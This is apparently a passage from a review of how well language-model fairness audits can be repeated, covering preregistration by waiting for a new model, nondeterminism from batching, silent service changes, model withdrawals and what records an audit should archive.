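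The low bar for success in the food-diary task makes those figures harder to interpret. With 100 pairs, a one-sided test is significant only at 59% or more, and just two of the 44 "manipulations" reached that level. A fair coin would land heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Many of the 44 were therefore probably due to chance, and chance results seldom carry over to another model.

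A better comparison is how often any configuration succeeded, whether or not it had worked before. In the published results for all models after the first, this rate was about 25% for the food diaries. Configurations that had just succeeded did so again 27% of the time, so searching the current model gave a manipulator almost no advantage. For the peer reviews, the rates were 12% and 26%, so the search still roughly doubled the chance of a false result.

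The protection was somewhat weaker against a strategic researcher. It stopped at least 60% of manipulations when the researcher registered either the configuration with the strongest result on the latest model or the one that had succeeded most often so far. When eligible models were limited to a single developer, it stopped at least half, though some of those figures rest on very few cases. The protection did little to hide real effects. When the food diaries were resampled to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as a second measurement with the same model did.

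Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would work less well, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated with at least one configuration, and a researcher free to search would find it. A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that OSF makes registrations public after a set period, which would at least expose the unused plans.

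The drawback is the wait. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days, with a median of 10.3.

### How well this fits a fairness audit

Neither of the two tasks was about fairness. Thomas and colleagues used models as measuring instruments, whereas an audit measures the model itself. The authorship of a peer review doesn't change when a new model comes out, so a result that vanishes with the next model was probably wrong. But if an audit finds that one model favours Emily and its successor doesn't, the first finding may have been correct, and the developer may have fixed the problem.

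Auditors of a specific model can't wait for the next model. A court that wants to know whether an employer's screening tool discriminated last year needs an answer about that tool. The protocol also doesn't stop the developer from searching for favorable results, because the developer has the model before its release.

It fits better when the claim is about language models in general, or when an auditor plans to test every new release from one developer. Limiting the audit to one developer would make the wait longer. Based on the release dates in the study, the average wait for a new Anthropic model would have been about 28 days.

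The most promising use may be in choosing the judge. An auditor could save the named model's responses, register the rubric and have the next eligible judge score them. The audited model would stay the same, and the auditor could not have tuned the rubric to the judge. The evidence also applies most directly here, since both tasks involved labelling existing texts. The auditor would still need human labels to find out whether the new judge errs more on one group.

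### Sealed items, second runs and outside testers

In an audit of a named model, an outsider could write the résumés, publish their hash, and hand them over only after the auditor has registered the prompt, metric and judge. Suppose the auditor had tried 20 prompts on other résumés and picked the one with the largest gap. If that gap was due to chance, the prompt has only a 5% chance of producing a significant gap on the sealed résumés. If the prompt does produce a real gap, the sealed résumés will probably confirm it, but readers will still have to ask whether any employer would use such a prompt. With a hosted model, sealed résumés also work only once, because the first run sends them to the provider.

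A second registered run, as in Qistas, takes fewer resources but guards only against lucky random draws, not against a prompt or set of items chosen because it gave the desired result. If the model always gives the same answers at temperature zero, a second run at that setting adds no information.

Having an independent party run the test removes the person with the most to gain from the search, but that isn't sufficient. Chatbot Arena was independent of the developers it ranked, and the private testing still took place under its rules. Singh and colleagues recommend that the organizers publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. A fairness tester would need similar rules, especially if the developer is paying.

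For an audit of one named model, it is probably best to have an outside tester hold the sealed items, run the registered script twice and publish both results whatever they are. The auditor can still explore freely on other items, as long as they record what they tried in the registration.

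## Whether a finished audit can be repeated

The outside tester's two runs both take place while the model is still available. A court or another researcher may want to check the audit a year later, and there are three ways to do it:

| Kind of repetition | What it needs | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Re-analysing the saved responses | Raw responses, scoring code and the plan | A mistake in the code, or a choice the published report left out |
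| Sending the same requests again | Exact requests and settings, and access to the same model | Random variation, a change in the service, or another model behind the same name |
| Running the design on new items or models | Templates, cues, scoring rule and plan | The finding was specific to the original items or model |

Re-analysis should reproduce the published numbers exactly if it uses the judge's saved scores. The other two will nearly always give somewhat different numbers, so the person checking needs to know how much difference to expect.

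### Re-analysing the saved responses

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) re-analysed one of his own studies, which had ranked eight models by how consistently they turned written prompts into lists of rules and conditions when the request was repeated. Like many fairness audits, the study ended in a ranked table, though its subject wasn't fairness.

Much of the table depended on choices that a reader would not have noticed. Some prompts had been measured more than once, and switching between two equally defensible rules for combining the measurements changed four of the eight rows and moved the overall figure by 7 percentage points. The documentation described one tolerance as relative, but the code applied it as a fixed amount, which reduced the number of cases counted as stable from 80 to 50 of 98. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the worst model stayed last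 99% of the time, but the best stayed first only 68% of the time.

A DeepSeek model returned no usable answers, and Sarkar now suspects that his own software stopped waiting for them too early. Nobody can check this, because the saved files don't show whether it did and the model is no longer available.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling but doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to rounding.

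A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

To save time, a service processes requests from many users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics chip can do a whole sum by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the scores the model gives to each possible next piece of text. If two pieces have nearly equal scores, the change may switch which one is chosen, and the rest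 of the response can then differ. The answer to one user's request therefore depends slightly on how busy the service is.

Thinking Machines asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the software was changed to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 short requests in a separate test.

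A one-word answer has fewer chances to diverge than a long text. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the model's top choice for the next piece of text on 1.0% of prompts. Gao and colleagues describe their yes-or-no decisions at temperature zero as deterministic. If the same rate applied to their race audit, repeating the 48,048 requests for each model would change about 480 answers. Changes in both directions would largely cancel out in the average gap, but a pair-by-pair comparison of the two runs would show many mismatches.

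Caching, like batching, can make a model answer the same request differently. Services often store the processed opening of a request and reuse it when another request begins the same way, as matched requests usually do. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) links this reuse to differing answers even when requests are sent one at a time.

### Updates and withdrawals

The service can also change between two runs. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) stay fixed for each model identifier. But the company may change the software around the model, including its safety classifiers, and this occasionally causes small differences in behaviour.

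Such differences aren't always small. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias halved in seven weeks although the model's identifier hadn't changed, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The data don't show what had changed in the service.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a fairness audit over 13 months. Models decided whether to invest in a startup and how much to invest. The founders differed only in name, gender and university. Each run had 5,400 requests. Of the four models in the first run, in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier and through the same service a year later. In the first run, it gave founders from elite universities such as Harvard an average of €16,950 more than others. A year later, the difference was €12,966. Taken together,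 nine such effects had changed significantly (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect had changed significantly after the strictest correction.

A third run five weeks later closely matched the second, which suggests that something had changed during the year. But one repeat is weak evidence of how much an unchanged model varies between runs. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew by about a quarter in the same five weeks, with no announced change. The first run also didn't save the model name the service returned, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 produced those answers is the code that sent the requests.

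Companies give little warning before they withdraw a model. Facchini found that stated notice periods for standard models ran from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral promised six months but gave three for the models in the study. Sarkar lost four of eight models within ten weeks of measuring them. Yet New York City's hiring rule lets an employer rely on an audit for up to a year. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could in principle make an old model available for retesting, but it hasn't promised auditors access.

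### Perfect logs and unstable answers

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set out to learn whether a judge can predict from a half-finished solution if the final answer will be right. They preregistered tests that the judge had to pass first. It failed one in each of two campaigns, so they never reached the main question.

In the first campaign, a model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge saw part or all of a solution and gave the probability that it was correct. In an early version, the judge answered A or B, and swapping the meanings of the two letters tended to reverse its ranking of the solutions. Zhu and Zhang therefore asked every question both ways and averaged the results. They repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session and compared the two rankings of each set of four solutions, using a correlation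 that is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The plan required a median correlation of at least 0.90, but the median was 0.400.

In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten candidate solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of these requests, unchanged, at least 24 hours later. The plan required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78% did.

The technical records showed nothing wrong with either test. Every request had received a response in the right format, the hashes of the resent requests matched, and the service reported the same model name throughout. The two campaigns logged 52,988 request attempts in all, but the two verdicts are based on only 31 sets of solutions and 100 resent requests.

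The judge's probabilities were quite stable, typically changing by 0.0067 between repeats. The first failure occurred because the two closest solutions in a set typically differed by only 0.0000000003, so even these small changes were enough to reorder them. For 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. More data would not have helped, as the judge never passed in 500 attempts in a simulation with up to 748,000 requests.

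The second result depends heavily on how agreement is measured. The same 100 repeats agreed on the top candidate 95% of the time and on the order of any two candidates 98.6% of the time. A ranking of ten contains 45 such pairs, and one swap is enough to prevent an exact match. If Zhu and Zhang had chosen the measure after seeing the results, they could have called the judge almost perfectly stable.

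### Waiting, switching and self-hosting

Zhu and Zhang then looked for the source of the instability in the second campaign, using the same 100 requests:

| Comparison | Share of rankings that matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Same day | 80.5% |
| Different days | 80.0% |
| Four providers, same day | 74.0% to 87.9% |
| Own server, quiet | 98.7% |
| Own server, busy | 89.3% |

The overnight wait made no difference, and five more days of testing gave almost the same result. Results were noticeably less stable on one of those days, but no one could have identified that day beforehand from the records.

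Changing provider didn't solve the problem either. Only two of the four, OpenAI and DeepSeek, returned a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the setup that produced a response. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day's test, and responses with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than responses with different ones. About 12% of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its fingerprint stayed the same.

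The researchers' own server ran an open model with software designed to make the arithmetic independent of the batch. Without other traffic, it was much more consistent than the commercial services, but eight streams of other requests raised the share of mismatches from 1.3% to 10.8%. (These figures exclude badly formatted replies. If those count as mismatches, agreement is 92.8% without the other requests and 83.0% with them.) Heavy traffic can therefore cause as much instability as the commercial services showed, although the experiment doesn't prove that it was the cause there. An auditor who uses such software still has to check that it works under realistic load.

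Zhu and Zhang conclude that researchers should measure an instrument before fixing a threshold for it. They had set both thresholds without a trial run. About 1,000 trial requests, which cost them roughly three yuan (under half a US dollar), would have shown that 99% was unattainable. The next step is to simulate the threshold to check that a sound instrument would usually pass and a faulty one would usually fail. If single responses are too unstable, the plan can define the measurement as a combination of several. In their simulation, two combined rankings agreed 98% of the time when each came from five responses, and 99.9% when each came from nine.

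These results don't show how often a fairness audit would change on a second run. The task was arithmetic, and the researchers acknowledge that their design made the candidates nearly impossible to separate. An interview decision is a single choice, so noise has fewer ways to change it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* gives a closer comparison. When its requests were repeated after two to four weeks, Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time, but a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time within days. An auditor therefore has to measure the noise floor of the model being audited. It also helps to compare the conclusions of the two runs, as Qistas does, and not only the individual responses.

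### How long a fairness finding lasts

Even a repeatable finding may not apply to the next model. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 from 2023 favoured White names, and it favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the 12 later models tested on gender, ten significantly favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no clear gap. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap was 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 and 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and there was no clear gap in 2026.

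Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 caused the reversal. That is plausible, but their audit included only one model from the older generation, which isn't enough to show that 2023 models in general favoured White men. Size may matter as well as age. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names (3.01 points), while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had no clear gap.

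Facchini found more continuity. In all 16 runs, across five developers, the models favoured women and founders from elite universities. (A preference for elite universities isn't necessarily unfair, and Facchini doesn't claim it is.) This doesn't contradict the reversal, since every model in the study came out after GPT-3.5. But the form of the preference could change. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor did so 33 points more often. Among the founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who rechecked only those amounts would have concluded that the preference was fading.

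Other evidence suggests that findings can fail to hold for newer models. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports a rerun of experiments from mid-2024 on whether models trust people or algorithms more. Newer models from the same families behaved noticeably differently, and one of the main comparisons reversed slightly. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's charity appeals on newer models, both effects kept their signs, but neither was clearly different from zero.

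Young and Matthews compare their null result on pain treatment with earlier studies that found racial gaps, and suggest that later training has removed the most direct form of this bias. But the earlier studies used different cases and prompts, so the difference could come from the tests as well as the models. Young and Matthews also note that the same model families still show bias in other tasks, including recruitment.

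A finding about one model may not hold for another, even one from the same period. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models on a moral dilemma and found gender biases that differed between models, sometimes in opposite directions. A fairness result is therefore best reported with a model version and a date, and Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes instead of once a year.

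### What to archive

Once a model is gone, the saved files are all that remains of the audit. This is what they should contain:

| Record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Raw responses, including failed and excluded ones | Scoring and analysing the audit again without the model |
| Exact requests, with all settings | Confirming that a second run sent the same thing |
| Date and time of each request | Comparing results with announced changes to the service |
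| Model identifier requested, and the name and fingerprint returned | Noticing some substitutions |
| Provider and type of access | Using the same route to the model again |
| Judge version, rubric and raw verdicts | Telling a change in the judge from a change in the audited model |
| Code, configuration files and software versions | Recomputing every published number |

Small omissions can make an audit hard to repeat. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic's identifier for that model contains the date October 1, 2025. A reader who has only the short name can't tell whether the date or the name is wrong. Gao and Kreiss could not reproduce many of the results in one published bias study because its code loaded several models from folders on the original researchers' computers. Zhu and Zhang found that 19 of their early runs relied on configuration files that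 were stored elsewhere and had since changed, so they now treat conclusions from those runs as exploratory.

The archive is worth testing before publication by recomputing the results from the saved files alone. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) rebuilt its scores from raw responses in this way. One check failed only because Windows marks the ends of lines differently, a problem that is much easier to fix while the people who wrote the code are still working on it.

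Some responses can't be made public because they contain private conversations or because the provider's terms may forbid it. Zhu and Zhang offer their raw responses only on request, pending a review of those terms, but they have published the hash of every withheld file.
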